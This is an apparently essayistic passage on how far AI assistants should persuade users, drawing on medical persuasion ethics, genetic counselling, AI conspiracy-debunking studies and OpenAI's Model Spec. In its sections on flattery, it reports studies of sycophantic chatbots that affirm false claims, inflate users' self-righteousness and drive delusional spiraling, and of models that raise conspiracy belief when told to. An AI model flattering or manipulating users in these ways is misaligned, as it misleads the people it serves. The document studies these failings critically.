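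Shaw and Elger (2013), in *Evidence-Based Persuasion*, divide persuasion into three kinds. Removing a patient's biases is always mandatory. Recommending a course of action, with evidence and reasons, is usually permissible but sometimes inappropriate. Creating new biases is normally impermissible because it can amount to manipulation, though they allow rare exceptions. The physician Mark Crislip lists their practical recommendations in Science-Based Medicine's *two viewpoints*. These include finding out what the patient wants, giving impartial evidence on harms and benefits, and relying on reason, appealing to emotion only to counterbalance an emotion the patient already has. The doctor should also watch for changes in the patient's preferences, since persuasion is likely to cause some.

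"Always mandatory" is a strong claim, and it leaves open who decides what counts as a bias. A patient who cares more about feeling well this month than about avoiding a stroke in ten years might be biased towards the present, or might just have different priorities. Two critics, Powell and Partin, suggested judging communication by whether it leads to informed choices that fit the patient's values. In *The role of persuasion* (2013), Shaw and Elger reply that this was always their aim. If removing a bias leaves the patient with a new bias against their own deeply held beliefs, the persuasion has failed, even if the patient now takes the tablets.

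*Beneficent Persuasion* (Swindell, McGuire and Halpern, 2010) argues that when a patient's biases work against the patient's own long-term goals, the doctor should "rebias" the patient in the other direction. It draws on research showing that people's choices change with how a doctor presents the options. For example, vivid stories influence people more than statistics do, and people prefer harm from doing nothing to a similar harm from acting. The paper's suggestions include showing smokers a video of someone with advanced lung cancer, asking patients to imagine how much they would regret a missed diagnosis, and listing a treatment's benefits both before and after its side effects.

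Swindell and colleagues also recommend that doctors choose statistics for their persuasive effect. Suppose screening reduces deaths from a disease from five in 1,000 people to four. That is a relative reduction of 20% and an absolute reduction of one death per 1,000. They would have doctors quote the relative figure to encourage a mammogram that the patient ought to have, and the absolute figure to discourage a healthy person from having a needless full-body scan. Both figures are correct, but a patient who heard both conversations might feel tricked. Shaw and Elger would probably think that quoting only the more persuasive figure creates a bias.

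Swindell and colleagues attach conditions to all this:

- The goals must be the patient's own, and the doctor's task is to find out what they are.
- The doctor must not use the techniques to serve his or her own financial, religious or other interests.
- One option must clearly serve the patient's goals best. If the best choice is uncertain or depends on weighing different values, as with ending a pregnancy, the doctor should only explain which biases may be at work.
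- In the many cases in between, the doctor should ask about goals first, point out possible biases, and consider negotiating something like a trial period.

They give medication for high blood pressure and high cholesterol as one clear case, where they expect few people to object to these techniques. This comes close to endorsing step 5 for the blood-pressure user. A doctor following their advice could well bring up the father's stroke and ask how the patient would feel about missing the wedding.

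Doctors can't avoid influencing patients, because they have to mention one treatment first and the order affects the choice. This is the main defence of the persuasive techniques, but it doesn't justify influence that doctors can avoid. A doctor who has to put one option first can still give both the relative and the absolute figure. A stronger argument is that leaving patients alone with a bad decision only pays lip service to autonomy. That is a reason for doctors to speak up, which they can do without any of the techniques.

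### Agreeing without being convinced

Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, makes a distinction that would be useful to all these accounts. A doctor *convinces* a patient by changing what the patient wants, but *persuades* a patient, in Fleisje's narrower sense, by getting consent to something the patient still doesn't want. Fleisje considers only persuasion in this sense paternalistic, because it disregards the patient's preferences and may lead to treatment that goes against them.

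Among about 200 consultations filmed at a Norwegian hospital, Fleisje found ten in which the patient was reluctant to do what the doctor suggested. In one, a woman with bowel cancer preferred a drug that could cause diarrhoea to one that could cause numbness, because a previous doctor had told her the numbness could be incapacitating. Her new doctor explained how to avoid severe numbness and why diarrhoea could be more dangerous than it sounds. The woman changed her mind and said this doctor had told her more than the last one. In another, a man about to have a kidney stone operation wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block. The doctor asked about his fears, offered sedatives, argued at length, and finally said that a general anaesthetic was "actually scary in itself". The man agreed hesitantly but apparently still preferred the general anaesthetic.

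The man's consent had to last only until the operation, but the blood-pressure user has to take a tablet every morning with nobody watching, so agreeing without being convinced would be nearly useless. A user who says "Fine, I'll stay on them" may only be looking for the quickest way to get the rest of the menu. An assistant that wants to know whether it has convinced someone would learn more by asking what changed their mind than by counting the agreement as a success.

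Medical students are divided on whether doctors should try to persuade patients who reject medical advice. Muckler, Thomas and colleagues (2025) surveyed 237 students at one US medical school for *Medical Students' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians*. Almost all agreed that doctors should inform patients and make recommendations. But when a patient at very high risk of heart disease declined a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, only 48% agreed that the doctor should try to change his mind by reasoning. That rose to 64% when a patient having a heart attack wanted to leave hospital. In both cases, the remaining students included those who were unsure as well as those who disagreed. About 45% of the students had seen a doctor try to influence a patient's decision without making that clear to the patient.

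Patients also disagree about whether doctors should persuade them. *Ethical considerations if doctors persuade patients* reports interviews with 20 older women in and around Baltimore about doctors who persuade patients to stop having mammograms or to leave their homes after several falls. Some supported persuasion because of the health benefits, while others opposed it whatever the benefits.

### Counsellors who try not to steer

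Genetic counselling developed almost the opposite ideal. A *non-directive* counsellor helps people reach their own decision without guiding them towards one that the counsellor or clinic has chosen in advance. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (Eichinger, Elger and colleagues, 2024) reports that American counsellors adopted the principle in the late 1960s and that it spread to other countries about two decades later. Its supporters wanted to break with medical paternalism and especially with eugenics, which had used genetics to decide who should have children. Germany and Switzerland now legally require non-directive counselling for prenatal tests, tests related to family planning, and tests that predict a disease before symptoms appear.

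*The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* (2022) identifies two parts to the ideal of non-directive counselling: full and unbiased information, and an empathetic relationship that helps people work towards their own decision. Critics have attacked both, arguing that a counsellor's words, tone and facial expression reveal an opinion and that there is no neutral way to describe a risk. Some people also find neutrality unhelpful or even unkind. One of the 20 geneticists whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed called the approach "cruel for the patient". In *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, trainees in role-play exercises thought guidance was crucial when they played patients, but were reluctant to give any when they played the professional.

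The geneticists didn't agree on what the principle means. Some thought it ruled out any recommendation. If a parent asked, others would say what they themselves would do, and add that they had never been in that situation. One stated an opinion straight away, reasoning that parents would guess at one anyway and that it was better to be able to put it in context. At the other extreme, a few thought they could "steer" parents to the right decision as long as they didn't give orders.

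Several dropped non-directiveness altogether when delay could mean a sick newborn missed a treatment. One told parents that in such a case a genetic test was like an X-ray and had to be done. Many thought non-directiveness mattered most for decisions about having children and was declining elsewhere as genetic results increasingly lead to treatment.

This suggests that the ideal works best where medicine has no better option to recommend. Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, is the standard example. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A test can tell healthy adults whether they will develop it, but the result makes little difference to their medical care. Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, observed 21 consultations with 15 people at risk. The counsellors didn't recommend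 for or against the test, but they asked people to explain why they wanted to know and how they would cope with bad news. They also normally left a gap between the main discussion and the blood test. One counsellor wrote to a patient suggesting that she might think about waiting, because her mother had died the year before.

Non-directive counselling can therefore include searching questions. An assistant could use the same approach for the part of the rent-cap user's view that depends on values, by asking how much the interests of newcomers should count against those of current tenants. This approach would work poorly for the claim that the supplement can replace the drug, because the evidence there favours one answer.

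### What happens when doctors change their style

Conversations about childhood vaccines provide some of the best evidence on how a doctor's approach affects people with doubts. In a 2013 study, the paediatrician Douglas Opel and colleagues filmed 111 such conversations with parents in the Seattle area. Some doctors opened with a *presumptive* statement, such as "Well, we have to do some shots". Others asked a *participatory* question, such as "What do you want to do about shots?" Parents resisted in 26% of the conversations with a presumptive opening and in 83% of those with a participatory one.

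Doctors may have asked the open question mainly when they already knew that a parent was doubtful, so the opening probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When parents resisted, half of the doctors repeated their recommendation, and 47% of the parents they pressed then agreed. This is real-world evidence that step 4 can work, at least when the speaker is a doctor and the parent has to agree only once. In a later analysis of the same recordings, parents were much less likely to accept all the vaccines when the doctor opened with the open question, but more likely to rate the visit highly. Training an assistant on users' ratings could therefore lead it to use the approach people prefer even though that approach protects fewer children.

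In *motivational interviewing*, a gentler method, the counsellor asks open questions, explores the person's mixed feelings, and asks permission before offering information. Arnaud Gagneur and colleagues used it with 1,223 new mothers in Quebec maternity wards. The share who intended to vaccinate their babies rose from 78% before the conversation to 90% afterwards. The study had no control group, and parents who intend to vaccinate don't always do it.

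A counsellor using this method still has a goal for the conversation. Muckler and colleagues note that some ethicists reserve the method for patients who are ambivalent about a change they themselves want. The blood-pressure user may not be ambivalent at all. But the assistant needs to know whether this person is willing to hear the evidence, and it can easily find out by asking permission.

Chatbots have had mixed results with the same task. In a 2025 trial by Neil Sehgal and colleagues, 930 vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, read official health material, or received no message. The chatbots increased parents' intention to vaccinate compared with no message, but did no better than the official material. Their effect had faded 15 days later, while the effect of the official material was still present after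 45 days. The conversations lasted only about three minutes, so longer ones might have done more. Still, for a user who wants to think the question over, a link to a good leaflet may be more useful than a very persuasive reply.

### How far an assistant resembles a doctor

The medical case for persuasion depends on facts about doctors that are often not true of AI assistants. Swindell and colleagues say their proposal relies on trust that doctors will put patients' interests first, as their professional duties require. A doctor who abuses that trust can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is still unclear who is responsible if an assistant talks someone into a harmful decision. An assistant's developer also has a commercial interest in keeping users happy and coming back, which may conflict with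 telling them something unwelcome.

A doctor can also take the patient's blood pressure. An AI system may diagnose very well from a full case file, but the assistant in our example has only a few typed sentences. It can't tell from those whether one option is clearly best for this patient, even though one would be for most patients with high blood pressure.

Most patients see several doctors over the years, whose styles and opinions differ. Zohny and colleagues call this a kind of natural lottery. They admit that it is unfair, but suggest that it may keep patients from getting stuck in one way of thinking. An assistant that uses one persuasive style with millions of people removes some of that variety. Letting each user choose a style might restore it, but a patient who dislikes being challenged could then choose never to be challenged.

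Zohny and colleagues also had GPT-4 write conversations in which a doctor followed each of Emanuel and Emanuel's four models with the same breast cancer patient. GPT-4 broadly imitated the four styles, as they had wanted to show. More worryingly, in the published excerpts its paternalistic doctor pressed the patient to have her breast removed, calling this the most definitive option. Emanuel and Emanuel's own paternalistic doctor recommends a smaller operation with radiotherapy, because survival is the same and the cosmetic result is better. GPT-4's deliberative doctor also suggested the smaller operation.

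The difference could be due to chance, since only a few excerpts were printed. Or the instruction about *how* to talk may have changed the medical advice, perhaps because an authoritative manner and drastic treatment tend to appear together in the text the model learned from. A developer who tells an assistant to be firmer about health should check that it doesn't also give wrong advice more often. The deliberative doctor, meanwhile, was closer to the interpretive model. It mostly asked the patient what she valued and fitted the treatment to her answers, and it didn't argue that any value was worthier than another.

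Some of the differences favour the assistant. Emanuel and Emanuel complain that doctors lack the time for proper deliberation, and an assistant has as much time as the user wants. Zohny and colleagues cite a study of health interviews in which people who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves. An assistant also has less power over the user than a doctor has over a patient. The man with the kidney stone depended on the hospital for his operation, and people at risk of Huntington's disease need the clinic's cooperation to get the test, so both had reason to please the professional. The blood-pressure user would lose only a menu by closing the window.

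The conditions that medical writers place on persuasion therefore carry over unevenly:

| Condition for persuading a patient | Can an assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| Tell the patient the main risks and alternatives (informed consent) | Yes, often in a sentence or two |
| Find out the patient's own goals first (Swindell and colleagues; Shaw and Elger) | Yes, but only by asking, since a request for a menu reveals little |
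| Be open to correction on facts and values (Savulescu) | Yes, if its developer trains it to concede good points |
| Know the patient well enough to discuss what they should value (Emanuel and Emanuel) | Rarely, unless it remembers earlier conversations |
| Be sure that one option is clearly best for this patient (Swindell and colleagues) | Seldom, without readings, records or an examination |
| Have no interest of one's own in the outcome (Swindell and colleagues) | Hard for the user to verify |

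The conditions an assistant can easily meet are mostly those for informing people and discussing their reasons. It struggles to meet the conditions that Emanuel and Emanuel set for arguing about a patient's values, and those that Swindell and colleagues set for using a patient's psychology to change a decision. Medical ethics therefore gives an assistant good grounds to warn the blood-pressure user and explain why, but much weaker grounds to use the father's stroke to sway them.

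Doctors can also follow up. A doctor who fails to persuade a patient can arrange a blood pressure check in two weeks and use the reading as evidence, or agree to a supervised trial without the tablets. An assistant can suggest the same check, and a home monitor would give the user evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the assistant. But the assistant usually can't make sure the check happens or see the result, unless the user comes back and mentions it.

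## How restraint differs from silence, false balance and flattery

An assistant that holds back will leave some people with false beliefs it could have corrected, and some of those beliefs do serious harm. People stop taking medicine they need, lose their savings to a fraud or cut off relatives over an imaginary plot. Few of them know anyone with both the facts and the patience to talk it through, but an assistant usually has both. If a few minutes of argument could correct many of these people's mistakes, an assistant needs a good reason to hold back.

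### What a conversation can correct

For a long time, many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories satisfy a need for control, certainty or belonging, so the most committed believers would ignore evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that the evidence people had been offered was too general.

Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and each participant rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, responding to the participant's reasons. A control group talked to it about something else. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

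In the figures first published, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first experiment, 27% of those who heard the counterarguments ended up thinking their theory was more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant fading of the effect.

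In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20% in belief in conspiracy theories that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

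Other researchers, often including members of the original team, have found similar effects. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports them for antisemitic theories, and *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports them for theories about health. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people think the AI is a human. These results make it hard to defend restraint on the grounds that arguing is useless.

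### Which part of the conversation does the work

An assistant could still show restraint at little cost if the evidence changes people's minds and the pressure adds nothing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this in two experiments with 2,193 people, by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment included these versions:

| What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
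|---|---|
| Argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| The same, but told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The same, at about half the length | 13.8 |
| The same, after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so the instruction to persuade may still have a smaller benefit. In the second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, about four-fifths of the 14.6-point drop after a full conversation. A chat about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4 points.

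The evidence apparently has to address the person's own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a large language model lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. The reduction from a fixed list of the known facts was only about one point. Evidence of any longer-term effect on how people judged later events was mixed.

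Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election, comparing tailored conversations with a bare statement that they were wrong. The conversations reduced confidence in the claims more than the bare statement did, but tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. Responding to the reasons a user gives is part of any good answer, and it doesn't require predicting which emotional appeal will work on them.

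These results suggest that an assistant loses little by avoiding steps 4 and 5 if the user gets a full answer at step 3. However, the AI in these experiments presented its evidence without being asked. A restrained assistant gives its main reason and offers more, and some users who would have changed their minds won't take up the offer. This is probably the largest drawback of restraint, and none of these experiments measured how many users it would affect.

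### Stafford's case for persuasive AI

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* argues that AI's persuasiveness is good news because it comes mainly from facts and evidence. On this view, AI has no special access to people's minds. It persuades by giving reasons, as people always have, and its success reflects well on human reasoning. Books can also be full of lies, and people have learned to live with them. If a model starts spreading falsehoods, people will stop trusting it, and it will no longer persuade them.

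Trust may take a long time to adjust, though. Costello and colleagues found that AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories when told to, although later corrections reversed the effect. Stafford notes that the more persuasive models in one study of political persuasion tended to be less accurate, and that inaccuracy did not appear to affect how much they persuaded people. Even if unreliable models eventually lose their audience, that will be too late for a patient who has already acted on bad advice.

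If Stafford is right that people are persuaded mostly by facts, that is a good reason to give users facts but a much weaker reason to press them, because pressing mainly repeats facts they have already heard.

### Three habits that resemble restraint

People who object to restraint are often thinking of keeping quiet, pretending that the evidence is balanced, or giving in to please the user. These habits differ from restraint but can look like it, because in each case the assistant doesn't argue.

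Silence leaves the user without a fact they would want. If the assistant writes the rent-cap user's letter without comment, the user may first hear about the effect on newcomers from an angry reply in next week's newspaper. A restrained assistant would write the letter and add:

"I think the claim that a cap will lower rents is too strong. Caps hold down rents in the homes they cover, but people still looking for a home may pay more. I can go through the studies, or suggest wording easier to defend."

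Not every omission is a failure of this kind. If the flat-Earth user mentions their belief while asking for a pancake recipe, the assistant can just give the recipe. This user already knows that almost everyone disagrees, so they lose very little if the assistant says nothing, but the rent-cap user may never have heard the problem with their claim.

False balance avoids an argument by misstating the evidence. A restrained reply to the flat-Earth user leaves no doubt about where the evidence points:

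"The Earth is round, and the evidence for that is overwhelming. I'm happy to explain how we know, or we can leave it there."

Restraint limits how hard the assistant pushes a conclusion, but it is no reason for the assistant to sound less sure than it is. Exaggerating its certainty would be just as inaccurate as understating it, for instance if it told the rent-cap user that economists all agree. Sometimes the honest answer is to admit uncertainty. Soon after the attempt on Trump's life, people knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, and the AI in the experiment on unfolding conspiracies spent more of its replies urging caution than with older theories. It could say that the motive was unknown without treating a secret plot as equally likely.

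Sycophancy gives up the assistant's view to please the user. Suppose the blood-pressure user says, "I've read a lot about this and I'd like some support." A sycophantic assistant might praise their research and call the supplement a great step towards natural health. A restrained one could reply:

"I can see you've put a lot of thought into this. I still think stopping the tablets is a mistake, for the reason I gave. It's your decision. Here is Thursday's menu."

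A restrained assistant and a flattering one may both stop arguing, but only the restrained one still disagrees. The difference would be obvious if the user asked each for its opinion a week later. Models vary in how well they hold a position. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users kept repeating a false statement and seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

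### What flattery does to users

Sycophancy can do harm beyond leaving a mistake uncorrected. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

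Two related experiments with written scenarios found the same pattern. Giving the replies a colder, more machine-like style made no detectable difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people the advice came from an AI. Changing an assistant's tone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

This comparison of two kinds of AI can't show whether the sycophantic version made people more self-righteous than no advice would have. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who decided without AI. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else, after first saying which way they were leaning. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they used the AI than if they decided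 without it.

Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because the AI's advice still contained useful information and users allowed for its bias. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, and users found it less useful. Flattery can therefore weaken a correction without cancelling it. Flattery may matter more in a quarrel with a friend, where people want to hear that they were right, than in an investment decision. The blood-pressure user, who has asked for support, is probably closer to the person in the quarrel.

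### Whether restraint is itself paternalistic

Suppose the assistant knows an argument that would persuade the blood-pressure user but withholds it because it thinks they will reason better without pressure. It has decided, without asking, how much argument the user should hear. This looks like epistemic paternalism, as when a judge keeps evidence from a jury.

The objection applies to an assistant that hides the argument. It is much weaker against one that says it disagrees, gives its main reason and offers the rest, because the user can hear the rest by asking. The offer has to be specific, such as "I can show you what the trials found about strokes", because the user wouldn't learn from "Let me know if you have any questions" that there is anything worth asking about.

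The assistant's reason for holding back also matters. If it stops because the user asked for a list of options, it is respecting a request and isn't trying to manage how they think. But suppose the user said, "Part of me wants to stay on the tablets, so give me every argument you have," and the assistant refused in order to protect their autonomy. The charge of paternalism would then be fair, because the assistant would be overruling the user's own decision about how to think the question through.

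Restraint also should not lead the assistant to leave out a relevant fact because it is moving. A full answer about the user's own risk should mention their father's stroke, whatever effect the assistant expects that to have.

### Whether declining to argue favours what the user already believes

Another objection is that an assistant still influences people when it declines to argue, because a user who arrives with a belief that nobody challenges will probably leave with it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in a preprint that when someone states a view and asks what to do, an AI that offers suggestions without questioning that view can seem to endorse it.

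An AI can strengthen a belief without openly praising it. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. The standard chatbot behaved just like one told to provide examples that fitted the user's guess, and such examples could leave people very sure of a guess with little evidence for it. People given random examples of the true rule saw numbers they hadn't expected.

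This is a good reason not to treat silence as neutral. But an assistant that says "I think this is a mistake, because..." has given the user evidence against their belief, so it is no longer simply favouring that belief. The existing belief still has some advantage, since a user who doesn't ask for more will often keep it.

That advantage is easier to justify than the one the assistant would gain by pressing, because the user can undo it with one question asking for the full evidence. A user whom the assistant has won over with selected arguments doesn't know that it left others out, so they can't ask for them.

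One could also defend the advantage by saying that a person's existing belief is their own, but this is less convincing if the belief came from a supplement label. The assistant could then ask where the user heard that the supplement works, and whether the source was selling it. These questions give the user a way to test the claim without relying on the assistant's authority.

### When the stakes should override restraint

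High stakes can lead an assistant to argue more urgently or more often. To argue more urgently, it can put the warning first and word it more bluntly, which takes the user a few seconds to read. Arguing more often means returning to a subject the user has closed, which needs a stronger justification because it goes against their stated wishes.

The blood-pressure user's plan for Monday calls for an urgent warning. The AI should give it before the menu and mention the risk of a stroke. High stakes alone don't justify repeating the warning every day, but a new symptom or a high reading would be a good reason to raise it again.

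An assistant should be more persistent in an immediate emergency. If it advises a user with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance and the user responds by asking about lunch, it should repeat the advice, because the illness may be affecting their judgement. It no longer needs to repeat the advice once help is on its way.

The argument from autonomy is weaker when others could be harmed, because a person's right to take risks with their own life doesn't extend to someone else's. Suppose the user also plans to swap their elderly mother's tablets for the supplement without telling her. The assistant may return to the subject whenever the plan comes up, and it should refuse to help with the plan. Refusing to help is different from trying to change the user's mind, and it protects the mother even if the user remains unconvinced.

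This exception needs a limit, since almost every political opinion affects other people. If it covered any belief that might lead to a harmful vote, the assistant could press the rent-cap user indefinitely. The exception makes more sense when the harm is direct and falls on identifiable people who have no say in the decision. Even then, changing a belief may not reduce the danger. In the experiment after Kirk's assassination, the conversations made people less conspiratorial but had no detectable effect on their support for political violence, which was already low.

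When a child is involved, how the assistant should adapt depends on whether the child is the user or the person at risk. A parent who wants to give a sick child the supplement instead of a prescribed drug is deciding for someone else, so the assistant can raise the danger again each time the parent asks for help with the plan. A child who is using the assistant has less experience judging arguments and may find it harder to contradict a confident AI, so the assistant should use less persuasive pressure. It should also explain more without being asked, as a teacher would, and in dangerous situations tell the child to find an adult they trust. However, the assistant often won't know the user's age.

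Delusions make getting help more urgent, but the assistant probably shouldn't argue harder in response to them. The debunking experiments recruited people online who believed mostly familiar conspiracy theories, so they are poor evidence about someone who is losing touch with reality. An assistant that agrees with such a person is the greater danger. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations in which even a perfectly rational user could come to believe something false while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Warning the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic made this much rarer, but it still generally happened more often than with a chatbot that made things up regardless of what the user believed.

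If a user says their neighbours are sending them messages through the television, the assistant should say calmly that it doesn't think this is happening, and acknowledge how frightening it must be. It should keep to that view whenever the user asks for help interpreting the messages. Debating each new piece of evidence could easily turn the conversation into a longer investigation of the messages, so the assistant would do better to encourage the user to contact a doctor or someone they trust, and to do so immediately if they might hurt themselves or a neighbour.

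## What developers' published rules ask of an assistant

A developer has to decide in advance, for millions of conversations, whether an assistant should mention a mistake and how often it may bring the mistake up again. OpenAI has published its answers in successive versions of its Model Spec since May 2024, and has changed its position on persuasion in that time. This section covers OpenAI's rules and does not draw on Anthropic's constitution.

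### From "don't change minds" to "seek the truth together"

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included a default called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The assistant was to "inform, not influence", and to make users feel heard. If presenting facts clashed with the aim of not influencing users, the assistant should still present them, but acknowledge that people can believe whatever they want.

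OpenAI illustrated this with the example of a user who believes the Earth is flat. The assistant first replies that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, and asks why the user brought it up. When the user insists that the Earth is flat, the ideal reply is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" In the bad reply, the assistant apologises, refuses to endorse the claim and calls it a misconception.

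The bad reply is preachy, but the ideal one drops the disagreement as soon as the user pushes back. OpenAI seems to have seen this problem, since it asked specifically for feedback on this principle. It was unsure how much responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation, and how to determine what is factual.

Mowshowitz criticised this version's ban on changing minds. The later experiments on conspiracy beliefs support that criticism, because an assistant that gives good evidence will influence people whether or not it tries to.

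When OpenAI reorganised its rules in February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a section called "Seek the truth together", which compares the assistant to a human assistant of high integrity who helps people make their own best decisions. The assistant should avoid steering users to serve an agenda, but should also work out what they are trying to do and criticise their ideas when appropriate. OpenAI noted that users had asked for more of this criticism.

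The old heading disappeared, but the flat-Earth example remained, with one change. By October 2025, the reply to the user who insists had become "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" The assistant still stops arguing, but it now maintains its disagreement.

### What the October 2025 version allows

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" (OpenAI, 2025). Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial subjects. OpenAI argues that such refusals implicitly endorse the status quo, so it accepts at least part of the objection that silence isn't neutral.

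An assistant clearly has its own agenda if it pushes a paid subscription on someone who doesn't need it. It is less clear whether it has one if it tries to help a user with high blood pressure avoid a stroke. OpenAI lets the assistant assume that users want to learn, improve themselves and find the truth, unless there is evidence otherwise. Under that assumption, correcting a mistake serves the user's own goals.

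That assumption could justify almost any amount of arguing, since the user never has to state the goal. OpenAI therefore also limits how the assistant may correct people. The assistant should be brief and respectful, "never becoming annoying, persistent, or argumentative", and should respect the user's decision once they understand the concern.

OpenAI gave a broader reason for this caution in March 2026. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. The same worry applies to persuasion, because an assistant that pushed users towards better beliefs would be pushing them towards whatever its developer had trained it to consider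 better.

On factual questions, OpenAI wants the assistant to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should describe the laws, norms and arguments without taking a stance. But it should clearly say that genocide and slavery are wrong.

One approved reply to a question about affirmative action is "I don't have any opinions on that". This is a less honest way to stay neutral than declining to give an opinion, at least if the model would lean one way when pressed. Another approved reply, for a user who demands that the assistant pick a side in a debate, is to flip an imaginary coin, which makes it obvious that the answer is not a considered view.

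When there is no valid opposing view, OpenAI wants the assistant to answer plainly, without false neutrality, but still not try to persuade the user. Greater certainty therefore changes what the assistant says about the evidence but not how much it pressures the user. Similarly, the assistant should use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" when it could be wrong, and be more explicit about its doubts when a mistake could do serious harm.

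OpenAI approves of one answer that looks like false balance. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the assistant may reply that some people believe in her and some don't, because a child might be listening.

The limits on persuasion mostly don't apply when the user asks to be persuaded. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should make the case for taxes. OpenAI's example of a bad reply is "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" In 2024, OpenAI had called nearly the same sentence ideal for the flat-Earth user, who had not asked for an argument.

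Politics is an exception. OpenAI bars the assistant from creating content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or group, and users cannot override this rule. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the assistant to change his view. The assistant should decline to tailor its persuasion to him, but it may offer general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests.

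The father has consented, so most philosophical objections to persuading him no longer apply. OpenAI's reason for refusing is practical, since the assistant can't check who is typing and anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. However, the rule removes less persuasive power than it seems to, because the assistant can still give the father as many facts as he likes.

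Applied to the five steps of influence, the October 2025 rules come out roughly as follows:

| Step | OpenAI's position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Say nothing | Counts as lying by omission if the assistant deliberately withholds a fact that would materially change the user's understanding |
| 2. State the disagreement once | Encouraged, if brief and respectful |
| 3. Give the evidence when asked | Expected, including a one-sided case if the user wants one |
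| 4. Argue unasked and return to the point | Discouraged by default |
| 5. Choose arguments for their effect on this person | Manipulation and selective emphasis count as steering; tailored political persuasion is off limits even on request |

OpenAI's rule against persistence is a *guideline*, the weakest of its levels of authority, so a user can override it without explicitly saying so. An assistant can therefore nag a patient who wants repeated reminders to take their tablets.

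### The flat-Earth user and the newscasters

OpenAI's published rules give two possible endings to a conversation with a user who believes the Earth is flat. If the user simply insists, the assistant briefly restates the scientific consensus and stops. If the user says the horizon looks flat to them, the assistant explains that the Earth is too large for its curve to be obvious from the ground, and that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts.

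The second user gives a reason for their doubt but doesn't ask for evidence, and OpenAI treats the reason as enough to justify offering some. This seems sensible, because few people in ordinary conversation formally request a rebuttal. But the boundary between steps 3 and 4 then depends on how the assistant reads the user, and an eager assistant could treat every remark as an invitation to argue.

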